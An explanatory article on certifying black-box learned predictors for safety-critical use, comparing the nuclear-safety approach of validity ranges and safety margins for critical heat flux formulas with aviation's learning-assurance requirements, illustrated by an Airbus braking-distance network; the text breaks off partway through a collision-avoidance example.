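# Certifying black-box learned predictors by validity range and safety margin

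## What it means to certify a learned predictor

A learned predictor is a function fitted to data that maps measured inputs to an estimate, such as how much runway an aircraft needs to stop; a class, such as whether a chemical is toxic; or a risk score, such as how likely a patient is to fall gravely ill. A regulator or an authorised body commonly has to certify a predictor before a company may put it into a safety-critical system, which is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Certification is the finding that a product is safe enough for a stated use.

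Many learned predictors are black boxes. An engineer can compare a black box's outputs with the truth, but cannot usefully explain from its inner workings why the outputs are right. Engineers have long faced a milder form of this problem with empirical formulas, which they fit to experiments because theory alone does not supply them. They test such a formula on data not used to fit it, state the conditions in which it applies, and add a margin to cover its error. The dispute is whether the same treatment is enough for a learned predictor.

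### A network that estimates braking distance

Some aircraft carry a system that uses an estimate of the braking distance to warn the crew when the runway ahead may be too short to stop on. Manufacturers have physics models for such quantities that authorities have validated, but these reference models usually take too much memory and computing time to run on board. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes an Airbus research project that replaces the reference model with a small neural network, which is a function built from layers of weighted sums. A training program adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples.

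Underestimating the runway length an aircraft needs is dangerous because the aircraft may run off the end, whereas overestimating it may only rule out a usable runway. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, therefore defined safety as overestimating the reference model with high probability.

The team obtained its examples by running the reference model, and divided them into separate sets. The training data, 544,000 examples, served to set the weights. Another 181,000 examples formed the calibration data, which the team kept out of training and used to measure the network's error and set its margin. The last 181,000 were test data, for checking the finished product. (The vocabulary varies between fields. Nuclear engineers say "validation data" for calibration data, while machine-learning engineers keep that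 name for examples that guide design choices during development.)

After ordinary training, the network was accurate, with a mean squared error of 5.3, but unsafe, because it underestimated the distance in about 55% of test cases. Ordinary training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so roughly half the errors should be underestimates. To correct this, the team found the largest underestimate in the calibration data and raised every prediction by that amount. The added amount is a safety margin, the distance kept between a prediction and the limit it protects. With the margin in place, Ducoffe reported underestimates in at most 1 test case in 100,000. The team could prove only a weaker bound, at most 4 in 10,000, because the proof has to allow for an unlucky draw of calibration data. The chance of a draw unlucky enough to break that bound was one in a billion.

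This reduced accuracy. Even in the best version, which the team had trained with the coming shift in mind, the mean squared error rose to 94, so the typical error grew about fourfold.

Ducoffe presented the network as research and reported no certificate for it. A certificate would have to state the network's use, the margin, the proven bound and the validity range, which is the declared set of inputs or conditions in which the predictor may be used. For a braking-distance network, that might mean limits on weight, approach speed and runway condition. The validity range should contain the expected domain, which is the set of conditions in which aircraft will actually use the network. Ducoffe noted that authorities require the studied domain to be larger than the operational one.

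The drawback of a larger domain is that the bound of 4 in 10,000 is an average over the conditions from which the team drew its examples. Suppose all the underestimates fell within 1% of those conditions, such as heavy aircraft on wet runways. The network could then fail in 4 out of 100 cases there, and an airline that mostly flew in those conditions would see the higher rate even though the network was unchanged. This difference between the cases met in use and the cases in the calibration data is called a distribution shift.

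### Why the rules for software do not fit

Conventional aircraft certification works down from the functions of the whole aircraft. Engineers list the ways each function can fail, and the worse the consequence, the lower the probability of failure they may accept. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative analysis in which a wrong pitch angle counts as catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion approaches, while a failure to detect the runway counts as major and may occur at most once in ten thousand.

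The software then has to satisfy the DO-178C standard. Developers trace every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code, and the test results. They also trace in the other direction, to make sure every line of code serves a requirement.

Nobody can trace each parameter of a learned function to a requirement. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, fitted a network with 17,088 parameters to a six-input function from an aircraft simulation. An engineer can write a requirement for the whole network, such as that it must never underestimate the function, but she cannot say what part of that requirement any single parameter fulfils. Training set the parameters automatically to fit examples, and no requirement or law of physics dictated their values. The problem is worse for larger networks, which, as Durand and colleagues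 point out, can have millions of parameters, use different subsets of them for different inputs, and compute intermediate quantities that people cannot interpret.

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) described machine learning as a move from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write the rules, and now a training procedure derives them from data. On this view, the specification has to cover the data and the training as well as the code. They found no certification method for such software at the time. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, also judged that standards refined over decades for classical programming did not support development with machine learning.

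The position has changed slowly since then. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reported that standards bodies were just beginning to write down ways to control the risks of machine learning, and that some safety standards forbid certain uses of it outright. Its first finding was that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers will have to reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. The report also treated a learned component's training examples as its specification, and concluded that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs.

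One option is to extend the tracing to the data. Another is to judge the predictor by its performance without examining its internals, as engineers already do when they qualify hardware. Durand and colleagues argued for this second option. They proposed that a separate quality team hold a "certification set" of test data that the developers never see, and that the predictor pass or fail on that set. Two of them had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Xwing, which was then seeking certification for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The group's case also rests on how the network is used. It only finds the runway in a camera image and does not operate the controls, and conventionally certified systems check its output before anything else in the aircraft relies on it.

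Certification in this field already relies heavily on performance data. Airbus describes its certified landing performance as a set of models that its engineers build and validate from flight tests. Those models also include physical characteristics of the aircraft, such as those of the braking system, so an engineer can say what each part represents. With a black box, the engineer knows only how well the outputs agree with the data, and how well that agreement supports the next prediction depends on where the next input falls relative to those data.

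### Between the data points and beyond them

An example with one input shows why. Suppose an aircraft brakes at a constant 2 metres per second squared, so that from a speed of *v* metres per second it stops in *v*²/4 metres. An engineer who doesn't know this formula measures the stopping distance at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 metres per second and fits a straight line to the five results. The best fit is 30*v* − 887.5.

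Between 50 and 70 metres per second, the line is off by at most 12.5 metres on distances of 625 to 1,225 metres, so she adds a margin of 12.5 metres.

| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Fitted line (m) | Line plus margin (m) | Surplus or shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 625 | 612.5 | 625 | 0 |
| 60 | 900 | 912.5 | 925 | +25 |
| 70 | 1,225 | 1,212.5 | 1,225 | 0 |
| 80 | 1,600 | 1,512.5 | 1,525 | −75 |
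| 90 | 2,025 | 1,812.5 | 1,825 | −200 |

The corrected estimate is too short at every speed outside the tested range and at none inside it, and the shortfall grows with distance from the data. At 20 metres per second the line gives a negative stopping distance. Estimating beyond the data like this is called extrapolation, while estimating between data points is called interpolation. The engineer could have expressed her margin as a ratio, called a safety factor, by multiplying every estimate by about 1.02, but the estimate at 90 metres per second would have been little better.

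The five measurements don't show how quickly the line goes wrong above 70. The table can show this only because we know the true formula, and someone who knew that stopping distance grows with the square of speed would not have drawn a straight line. With a black-box predictor, we have no theory of why the fit works, so we can't tell how far past the data it will keep working.

Interpolation can fail too, although the example behaves well between the measurements because the true curve is smooth. Gauffriau and colleagues tested a one-input function with two sudden jumps. They took 200 points, raised each value by half a unit as a margin, and fitted a network to the result. On 100,000 new points from the same range, the network overestimated 99.5% of the time, leaving about 500 underestimates. Most of these were probably near the jumps, where the function changes by far more than half a unit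 between neighbouring points. The National Academies committee notes that safety between data points generally depends on assuming that the response there lies between the responses on either side, and that some learning algorithms do not readily behave that way.

### The proposal and the disagreement over it

The proposal under examination carries the engineer's procedure over to black boxes:

1. Measure the predictor's error on calibration data that played no part in training.
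2. Declare the validity range, and allow no use outside it.
3. Add a safety margin large enough to cover the measured error within that range.

The steps depend on one another. In the runway-detection example of Durand and colleagues, the estimated probability of failure was 5.8 in 1,000 approaches, against a target of 1 in 10,000. They had deliberately stopped the estimation early to show what a developer might do after missing the target. As one remedy, they suggested keeping the network unchanged and narrowing its validity range, so that the detector is used only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performed well. A developer can therefore lower the error by narrowing the range, or widen the range by accepting a larger margin.

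A safety margin can be much larger than a predictor's typical error. For the six-input aircraft function, Gauffriau and colleagues found that a plain network overestimated in 65.1% of test cases. Adding 300 units to the training values raised this to 100%, but it also raised the typical error from 3.3 units to 302.6. They still did not consider the result a guarantee, because overestimating in every test case does not prove that the network will overestimate on untested inputs.

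Another difficulty is that the three steps may not be able to certify a low enough error rate. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, but the most critical subsystems must fail at rates below one in a billion. The National Academies committee considered this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, because a wrong image label and a failure in an hour of flight are different events, and a braking-distance network with a few measured inputs has a much easier task than an image classifier. Still, the proven bound for the braking-distance network, 4 in 10,000, would not meet even the limit of 1 in 10,000 that Durand and colleagues set for a failure in the "major" class.

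There are four views on whether the three steps are enough. One comes from nuclear safety, where regulators have accepted empirical formulas on these terms. It holds that a well-tested range and margin are enough, whatever is inside the predictor. Aviation regulators hold that the developer must also show that the data and training are sound, an approach called learning assurance. Other engineers would base the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, on a fallback: a simpler system, procedure or person that takes over when the predictor must not be used. The strictest view is that nobody should certify a predictor for high-stakes use until someone can explain its correct answers.

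These views differ on four questions. The first is whether anyone can state a validity range for camera images, which have so many dimensions that every example lies far from every other. The second is whether a safety margin protects every case inside the range or only a certain share of cases on average. The third is what happens to inputs outside the range, since the out-of-range detector meant to catch them during use may itself be a learned function that makes mistakes. The fourth is whether the certificate stays valid when conditions change, as when a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital is later used on military veterans.

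## The view that range and margin suffice, from nuclear safety

Fuel rods in a nuclear reactor heat the water flowing past them. Boiling at the surface of a rod removes heat very well, because cooler liquid fills the space that each departing bubble leaves. Above a certain heat flow, though, vapour keeps the liquid off the surface. The rod then loses heat much more slowly, its temperature jumps, and its metal cladding may weaken or melt. The critical heat flux is the heat flow per unit of surface area at which this happens.

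Designers have to show that the fuel will stay below the critical heat flux, but no complete theory predicts its value, so they fit formulas to experimental data. According to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019), nobody fully understands what ultimately causes the transition in the most common type of reactor, although crowded bubbles probably block the liquid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff wrote the report, has reviewed such formulas since it began work in 1975.

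Formulas whose accuracy nobody can fully explain are used to protect reactor fuel. They are the best precedent for the view that a validity range and a safety margin are enough. A neural network is also a formula fitted to data, with many more coefficients. A regulator who accepts these formulas but rejects neural networks should be able to explain which difference between them justifies that decision.

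Kaizer and colleagues apply this view even to a model whose formula and coefficients were all guessed. If the model passed its tests, behaved in a physically reasonable way over its intended range and had a measured uncertainty, they write, "there would be no reason to disallow the use of that model".

The commission issued the report in March 2019 as a draft for comment. The draft was on the agenda of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2019) that November, and in March 2021 the commission's web page for Kaizer and colleagues still listed only the draft. The report is mainly useful as a record of what reviewers have accepted over some 40 years.

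### What a reviewer checks

The report sets out a generic safety case. Its main claim is that the formula can be trusted for its purpose. Three claims support it: the experimental data are appropriate, the developer generated the formula in a logical way, and the tests of its error are sufficient. The report divides each of these into narrower claims until a reviewer can settle each one by looking at evidence. For each of these narrower claims, Kaizer and colleagues rank the possible evidence from weakest to strongest and note which level the commission's staff have most often accepted. Weak evidence on most points could be enough for a formula used in a student's homework problem, but not for one used in a reactor safety analysis.

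The data come from test rigs that use electrically heated rods in place of fuel. The operators fix the pressure, the flow and the temperature of the incoming water, then slowly raise the power. When a sensor inside a rod detects a temperature jump, usually of 11 to 28 degrees Celsius in under a second, they record the conditions and cut the power. They repeat some points during the test campaign to see how much the results vary, and randomise the order of the tests as far as the equipment allows. They also measure the heat that leaks out of the rig, because ignoring it would overstate the critical heat flux, an error on the unsafe side.

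Reviewers pay close attention to whether the test bundle matches the real fuel. The rods pass through metal grids that hold them apart and stir the water, and Kaizer and colleagues say that the design of these grids arguably affects the critical heat flux more than any other factor. The simulations don't model the grids' effect directly, so the fitted formula has to account for it. Staff have therefore usually accepted only test grids identical to those in the reactor, apart from the number of rods they hold.

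The validity range therefore covers more than the formula's inputs. Even within the declared limits on pressure and flow, the formula could be wrong for a reactor whose fuel had a different grid. Learned predictors have the same weakness. The make of a hospital's scanner may affect a diagnosis without being an input to the predictor, and checking the inputs alone would not reliably reveal a change of scanner.

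### How much explanation the regulator required

The framework's goal G2.1, which covers the formula's mathematical form, shows how much developers had to explain in practice. A reviewer asks whether the formula contains the necessary inputs and whether the developer had sensible reasons for its form.

Formulas for critical heat flux typically have 5 to 10 inputs, such as pressure, the local flow of water and the fraction of that water that has turned to vapour. The weakest evidence that these are the right inputs is that the formula includes everything the experimenters measured. The next level of evidence is that it includes the inputs that earlier formulas used and that engineers consider most important. Staff have most often accepted evidence at this level. The strongest evidence would be a proof from first principles that nothing is missing. Kaizer and colleagues call such a proof an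 ideal, and they know of no understanding of the phenomenon complete enough to provide one.

The standard for justifying the formula's form is similarly modest. At the lowest level, the developer describes what the form is based on. At the middle level, which staff have most often accepted, she also describes how she developed it and justifies its essential elements. At the highest level, she adds a thorough history. None of the levels requires her to explain why the formula gives the right answers. Kaizer and colleagues say that no form is known to be best, and that the reviewer aims to understand how the developer arrived at hers.

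Even if a developer derived a formula's form from physical equations, reviewers still assume that the formula can predict only what its tests have shown it can predict. This strongly supports the view, because it means that the commission never relied on the theory inside the formula.

Reviewers do use physical knowledge when they look at the formula's outputs. The formula must not jump between data points, and it must not give impossible values, such as negative ones, in the conditions where engineers expect to use it. Its outputs should also rise and fall with each input as the known behaviour of boiling water suggests. Developers often choose coefficients to get these trends, even if the formula then fits the data slightly less well.

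An engineer can run the same check on a black box by changing one input at a time and plotting the output, but she has to know what the plot should look like. In a boiling-water reactor, for instance, colder water at the inlet should raise the power needed to reach the transition. Nobody can say how the output of a network that reads chest X-rays should change when one pixel becomes brighter. So the nuclear precedent shows only that a regulator can do without an explanation of the formula when reviewers know enough about the phenomenon to recognise a wrong answer.

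### Measuring the error

Past reviewers did not always insist on separate calibration data. The report's discussion of training data says that staff most commonly accepted formulas fitted to 80 to 100% of the measurements, but its discussion of calibration data says that they most commonly accepted a separate set, with 20 or 30% held back.

Some developers have used all their measurements both to fit a formula and to test it. They can estimate how much uncertainty this adds by repeatedly splitting the data at random, fitting the formula to one part and testing it on the other. Kaizer and colleagues put the added uncertainty at 2 to 3% even for well-formed models, but say it may be higher or lower. A large neural network can follow its training data much more closely than a short formula can, so its error on those data may be a poor predictor of its error on new cases. A network therefore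 needs separate calibration data.

A random split is also an easy test, because every held-back point has close neighbours in the training data. The framework describes a harder test, in which a developer fits the formula to experiments with one pattern of heating along the rod and measures its error on experiments with another. In a reactor, the heat is not spread evenly along a rod, and the pattern changes as the fuel ages. This matters to reviewers because many early experiments used evenly heated rods, which were the easiest to make. Those rods always reached the transition at the very top, which does not happen in real reactors, and engineers have recently questioned how useful the data are.

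The developer must also test the formula the way engineers will use it. Consider a test bundle of 25 rods in a square. The computer code divides the water around the rods into 36 channels and each channel into 48 levels, and the formula predicts a critical heat flux for each of the resulting 1,728 places. The experiment gives only one measured value. In a safety analysis, nobody knows in advance where the jump would occur, so engineers look for the place where the actual heat flux comes closest to the predicted critical value and treat it as the weakest point. The developer should therefore find the weakest point in the same way and compare the prediction there with the measurement, rather than using the prediction for the place where the sensor registered the jump.

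An error measured this way includes errors from the code that supplies the formula's inputs. If an engineer moves the formula to a different code or changes certain settings, she must remeasure the error, though she can reuse the old experiments. The same applies to learned predictors, which often receive their inputs from other software. A margin set for the predictor alone would not cover errors in those inputs.

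### The validity range as a box

Nuclear engineers state the validity range, which they call the application domain, as a list of inequalities. Pressure, flow and every other input must each lie between a minimum and a maximum. With two inputs the list describes a rectangle, with three a box, and with six the six-dimensional equivalent. A computer can instantly check whether a set of inputs lies inside.

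The drawback of a box is that it includes untested combinations. Suppose the experimenters ran low flows at low pressure and high flows at high pressure. They would have covered the whole range of both variables, but the box would also allow high flow at low pressure, where they had no measurements.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. If the tested conditions form a round region that just touches the sides of the box, that region fills 79% of the box with two inputs (a circle in a square), 52% with three (a ball in a cube), and only 8% with six. Real data don't form balls, but the example shows how quickly the untested corners come to fill most of the box.

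Kaizer and colleagues distinguish six kinds of region according to where the data lie.

| Region | Position | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Inside the box, with data in it and around it | Engineers may use the formula |
| Local hole | Inside the box, with little or no data in it but data all around | Reviewers generally accept use if the hole is not too big |
| Edge | Inside the box, with data on some sides only | Use is reasonable near the data, but needs another justification further away |
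| Isolated but understood | Inside the box and far from the data, but with a known reason to trust the formula | Engineers may use the formula if they can justify it |
| Isolated | Inside the box and far from the data, with unknown behaviour | Nobody should use the formula, but the box does not exclude it |
| Outside | Beyond the limits of the box | The computer code flags the use as improper |

Very slow water flow is an example of an isolated but understood region. Developers commonly build their formulas to predict a critical heat flux of zero when the flow is zero. The true value there is well above zero, so the formula is safe even without measurements. A developer must understand the physics of boiling to give this justification.

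The box's weakness is that it can contain isolated regions where nobody knows how the formula behaves. The computer code accepts an input there without warning, just as it would one in the middle of the data, even though the formula may predict something impossible, such as a negative heat flux. A formula's developers tend to know where these regions are and to avoid them, but a new user may not.

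Reviewers deal with this by looking at the expected domain, the conditions that occur in normal operation and in the disturbances that a plant's designers plan for. This domain is smaller than the box, and its shape is too complicated to write down. The data have to cover the expected domain well, but they don't have to fill the box.

To check this, the developer usually plots the inputs against each other in pairs and marks both the data and the conditions the plant will meet. Six inputs give 15 such plots. These plots can miss a gap that appears only when three or more inputs are combined, and Kaizer and colleagues knew of no method that considers all the inputs at once. They also had no numerical standard for how dense the data should be. Reviewers generally judge the density sufficient if it is similar to that of the data for models the commission approved earlier.

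Some sparse regions remain. The developer only has to identify those outside the expected domain, but she has to justify using the formula in any that lie inside it. She can show that the formula errs on the safe side in that region, that the fuel cannot operate there, or that the region is not sparse after all. If she can't show any of these and the plant needs to operate in the region, she can add margin there and leave the margin elsewhere unchanged.

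Finally, something has to stop people from using the formula outside the box. The framework describes four levels of response:

1. The code does not check, and the analyst looks for violations when she reads the output.
2. The code prints a warning and continues.
3. The code reports an error and continues.
4. The code reports an error and stops.

Staff have most often accepted the two strictest options. An analyst with many simulations to read may miss a violation, or may not realise how serious a warning is. Stopping the code does little harm here because it is running a safety analysis, and the engineer can revise the case and start again, whereas an aircraft crew that lost its estimate of braking distance during a landing could not.

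### Searching for errors on the unsafe side

A single margin for the whole range makes sense only if the formula's errors are about the same throughout it. Kaizer and colleagues concede that the errors probably vary, but they still consider the assumption reasonable if the errors look consistent and nobody has found an obvious region where the formula errs on the unsafe side by predicting too high a critical heat flux.

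Developers used to look for such regions by plotting the error against each input in turn. If no plot showed a trend, reviewers accepted that the error did not vary over the range. But these plots can miss a dangerous region. Suppose a formula's predictions are 10% too high when pressure is low and flow is high, or when pressure is high and flow is low, and 10% too low in the other two combinations. With equal numbers of tests in each combination, the average error is zero at each pressure and each flow. Neither plot shows a trend, although half the tests have a 10% error on the unsafe side.

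Kaizer published a better method in 2015. The engineer plots the errors against three inputs together, picks out suspicious-looking regions, and applies a statistical test to each. Recent reviews that used this method found several unsafe regions that needed more analysis or testing. Until then, the older plots were the most commonly accepted evidence, so some formulas may have passed review with similar regions undetected.

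An engineer has to spot the suspicious regions by eye and may overlook one, and the method handles no more than three inputs at a time. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. A test at the usual 5% level wrongly reports a difference once in 20 times, so someone who runs 14 independent tests has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. With a limited number of measurements, nobody can prove that no unsafe region exists, so the developer can say only that she looked and found no obvious one.

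When she finds one, she has to increase the uncertainty there. If errors differ between groups of tests, such as those with different heating patterns, she should base a single margin on the worst group. Treating groups separately could also help with the braking-distance network, whose proven bound holds only on average. An engineer could calculate a separate margin for heavy aircraft on wet runways, but she would have to think of that group first and have enough calibration data from it.

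### Working out the margin

In a pressurised-water reactor, where high pressure keeps most of the water liquid, engineers express the safety of a fuel rod as the predicted critical heat flux at each place divided by the actual heat flux there. Any ratio above 1 would be safe if the prediction were perfect. Because it isn't, the ratio has to stay above a somewhat higher limit, which acts as a safety factor.

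To find the limit, the developer takes each calibration test and divides the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. A result below 1 means that the formula erred on the unsafe side. If the results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, she calculates

95/95 value = *μ* − *k* × *σ*

limit = 1 / (95/95 value) + *b*

where *μ* is the mean of the results and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. The factor *k* comes from statistical tables and depends on the number of tests. The last term, *b*, is an extra allowance, often just the effect of rounding up. If the results are not normally distributed, she can use a distribution-free method instead, of the kind that the section on safety margins takes up.

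The result is a 95/95 limit, a bound that, with 95% confidence, covers at least 95% of cases. A case is covered if the true critical heat flux is at least as high as the bound. The 95% confidence allows for an unlucky set of tests. If the developer repeated the whole test campaign many times and calculated a new bound each time, about 95 in 100 of those bounds would cover at least 95% of cases.

The following figures are illustrative.

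| Tests | Mean | Standard deviation | *k* | 95/95 value | Limit, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.93 | 0.865 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.035 | 1.93 | 0.932 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 2.91 | 0.796 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 1.93 | 0.835 | 1.20 |

In the first row, the formula is right on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 7%. If it predicts a critical heat flux of 1,000 kilowatts per square metre at some point, the actual heat flux there may not exceed 1,000/1.16, or about 862. Halving the standard deviation lowers the limit to 1.08 and raises the permitted heat flux to about 926, so the plant could draw roughly 7% more heat from the same spot. Developers therefore benefit from making a formula more accurate under the existing rules, and the same benefit could justify using a learned predictor.

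In the third row, the formula is as accurate as in the first, but the limit rises to 1.26 because ten tests leave the true spread very uncertain. In the last row, the formula predicts values about 3% too high on average, and the calculation raises the limit to 1.20 to correct for this.

Developers sometimes add a larger allowance for an uncertainty the tests did not capture. Kaizer and colleagues consider an allowance above 1% undesirable, because it usually rests on engineering judgement and nobody can say why it should not be larger or smaller.

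A 95/95 limit is a weak guarantee if we read it as a failure rate. At the limit, as many as 5 cases in 100 could lie on the wrong side, more than a hundred times the proven bound for the braking-distance network. Nuclear regulators can accept this because a case on the wrong side is not in itself an accident. The requirement applies to the hottest rod in the core, and a rod that passes the critical heat flux does not necessarily fail immediately. Formulas fitted to steady conditions have also tended to err on the safe side when conditions change quickly, by predicting too low a critical heat flux. The margin on the formula is therefore one of several protections. A predictor would need a much stronger bound if any of its errors could cause an injury.

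The rule also differs between reactor types. In boiling-water reactors, where steam forms in the core by design, at least 99.9% of the fuel rods must avoid the transition. In a core with 50,000 rods, that would allow 50 to reach it. A separate calculation uses both the spread of the formula's errors and the design of the core, so the limit does not depend on the formula alone.

### What carries over to machine learning

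Much of this procedure works on any function that turns measured inputs into a number. An engineer can hold back calibration data for a neural network, draw a box around its inputs, look for regions of unsafe error and calculate a 95/95 limit without knowing what the network does internally. Kaizer and colleagues took some of their terms and methods from machine learning. The most natural candidates for the procedure are learned predictors of the critical heat flux, which an international benchmark has already compared.

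Other learned predictors lack some of the conditions that made the procedure work, such as a small number of inputs. Reviewers can look through 15 plots for a formula with six inputs, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and would need almost 50 million plots. The unsafe-region search, which considers three inputs at a time, is even less practical.

Another is knowledge of the physics. Engineers used it to work out which inputs to include, which trends to expect and where they could rely on a formula without data. It also lets them describe the expected domain, because they can simulate a plant's normal operation and likely disturbances before the plant runs. A developer whose predictor will be used on patients or street scenes knows much less about the inputs it will receive.

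Nuclear engineers also choose which pressures and flows to test, and if a review finds a gap, they can run more tests to fill it, though at considerable expense. But many learned predictors depend on data collected for another purpose. A hospital's records cover only the patients who happened to come, and a developer can't produce more cases of a rare disease to fill a gap.

Finally, a heat flux prediction can err on a safe side or an unsafe side, so an engineer can make it safer by moving it in one direction. The same method works for a braking distance and often for a risk score, but not directly for a predictor that names the object in a picture, because there may be no safer neighbouring answer.

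Kaizer has since tried to extend the approach to learned predictors in general. He gave a talk, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, for a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that writes standards on testing models. In it, he notes that engineers have used data-driven models for over a century and asks why machine learning should need separate treatment. He proposes treating a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people know more than the data show. A single framework could then serve for both.

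He derives the framework from axioms about what must be true of a trustworthy model, and a reviewer judges whether each can reasonably be shown to hold. He starts from axioms to catch new kinds of error, which a checklist based on past reviews might miss. That would address a weakness of the 2019 report, where the standard for enough data was often whatever had passed in earlier reviews. But the published abstract does not list the axioms, so outsiders cannot yet judge from it whether they are sufficient.

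Kaizer also limits the framework to predictors of physical values, which leaves out image classifiers and most medical diagnosis. He concedes part of the opposing case when he describes physics-based models. If people know more about such a model than they can learn from the data, someone who certifies a black box has less knowledge and has to make up for it with more data, a narrower range or a larger margin.

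Regulators as a group have been more cautious. In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the NRC sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the system is. They ask for the closest scrutiny where a failure could significantly affect safety. If people have time to verify an output before anyone acts on it, the regulators want a robust process for doing so. Otherwise, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to contain its failures.

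If engineers used a learned predictor of critical heat flux only in design, they could probably verify its outputs in time by comparing them with an older formula or running new experiments. The same predictor would be much harder to defend inside an automatic control system, even with the same range and margin. This departs from the view that range and margin suffice, because it makes whether a predictor is acceptable depend on how it is used.

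The three regulators also prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, since engineers can analyse more of the ways it may fail. They suggest that in many applications it may be best to pair the AI with a simple conventional system that prevents its unknown failures from causing harm. They write that for some uses the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI "would be very challenging to justify". They leave open whether better methods of analysis will change this.

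The joint paper does not approve any particular system, and its disclaimer says that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. Kaizer and colleagues do not cite a black box among the models that the NRC has accepted. A developer who wanted to license a black box could use the reasoning in these documents behind decades of decisions on fitted formulas, but she would have to argue that it still holds when the physical knowledge behind those formulas is missing.

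## The view that data and training must be assured too, from aviation

Nuclear reviewers relied on knowledge of the physics and the option of running more tests, which developers of learned predictors often lack. Aviation regulators have responded by asking for evidence of where the data came from, which conditions they cover and how developers trained the predictor on them.

The regulators don't rely on test results alone because a fault in the data can affect the test too. Suppose a team labels camera images for a runway detector and makes the same mistake in 2% of them. If the training and test images both come from this team, a network that learns the mistake perfectly will score 100% but still be wrong in 2% of cases, and more testing on the team's images would not reveal the problem. Testing also would not reveal that the aircraft carries a different camera if all the test images came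 from the camera used in development.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". EASA's remedy is learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the data and training until there are good grounds to believe the predictor meets its requirements. Those requirements include generalisation (working on new inputs) and robustness (working in adverse conditions).

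EASA set out the steps in March 2024, in Issue 2 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them as a team. The guidance is not binding, but developers can learn from it what the agency expects to ask for.

### The steps of learning assurance

The developer first describes who will use the whole system, for what purpose and in what conditions. Those conditions form the system's operational domain. From this she derives the validity range of the learned part, which aviation calls its operational design domain. This range may be narrower than the system's domain, for example if the aircraft can fly in weather in which the network doesn't work. It may also be wider in a few respects, because extra training data from outside the system's domain can improve the network. Some of its limits concern only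 the learned part, such as the brightness of a camera image or blur from vibration. Experts on the system then check whether the list of conditions is correct and complete.

Next, she writes requirements for the data. She has to state how accurate they must be, who may label them and how, where they come from, and how she will protect them from corruption. The data must also be complete, meaning they cover every part of the validity range, and representative, meaning conditions occur in them in the same proportions as in use.

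These two properties can conflict. Suppose an airline lands on ice once in 1,000 flights. A random sample of 9,000 landings would be representative but would contain about nine on ice. A set with 3,000 dry, 3,000 wet and 3,000 icy landings would cover ice well but overrepresent it. The developer could collect the extra icy landings and give each one less weight when she estimates the overall error, but to set the weights she would need to know how often ice occurs in service.

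She then divides the data into separate sets for training, for guiding design choices and for the final test. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data to fill gaps such as flight at the limits of what the aircraft can do. It makes an exception for networks that replace a trusted physics model, such as the braking-distance network. Developers may test these networks entirely on the physics model's outputs.

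The developer must be able to trace the data back to their source and reproduce every change she made to them. A common change is to delete values that look like errors. If some of those values recorded real but rare events, she has removed the cases that matter most for testing the predictor, and only the record of the deletion would show it.

Before training, the developer must document the network's structure, the training algorithm, the starting values and the error she will accept. She must also show that repeating the training gives a similar result. After training, the network stays fixed, because EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service.

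Verification begins with the error on the test set, but it also covers several kinds of disturbance:

- The developer changes the training data slightly, or starts the training from different random values, and checks that the resulting network behaves much the same.
- She adds noise to the inputs, such as a sensor might produce, and checks that the outputs stay stable throughout the validity range.
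- She tests the network in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside the range, and on inputs that someone has designed to mislead it.

If the network fails, she may correct the data and train again. She may then need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. Finally, she converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and checks that the conversion has not changed its behaviour. EASA also asks for explanations of the network's outputs, in as much detail as the engineers and crew need.

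### From an operating concept to data requirements

A collision-avoidance system tells pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft is on course to hit theirs. One such system, ACAS X, looks up its advice in tables that are too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware. A neural network can replace the tables with a much smaller function, but it makes some errors. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied EASA's early steps to a research system of this kind, PYCASX, in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

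The team began with the operating concept. PYCASX gives last-resort advice in one class of European airspace, and only if both aircraft broadcast their positions. The pilot flies the advised manoeuvre only after deciding that it is safe.

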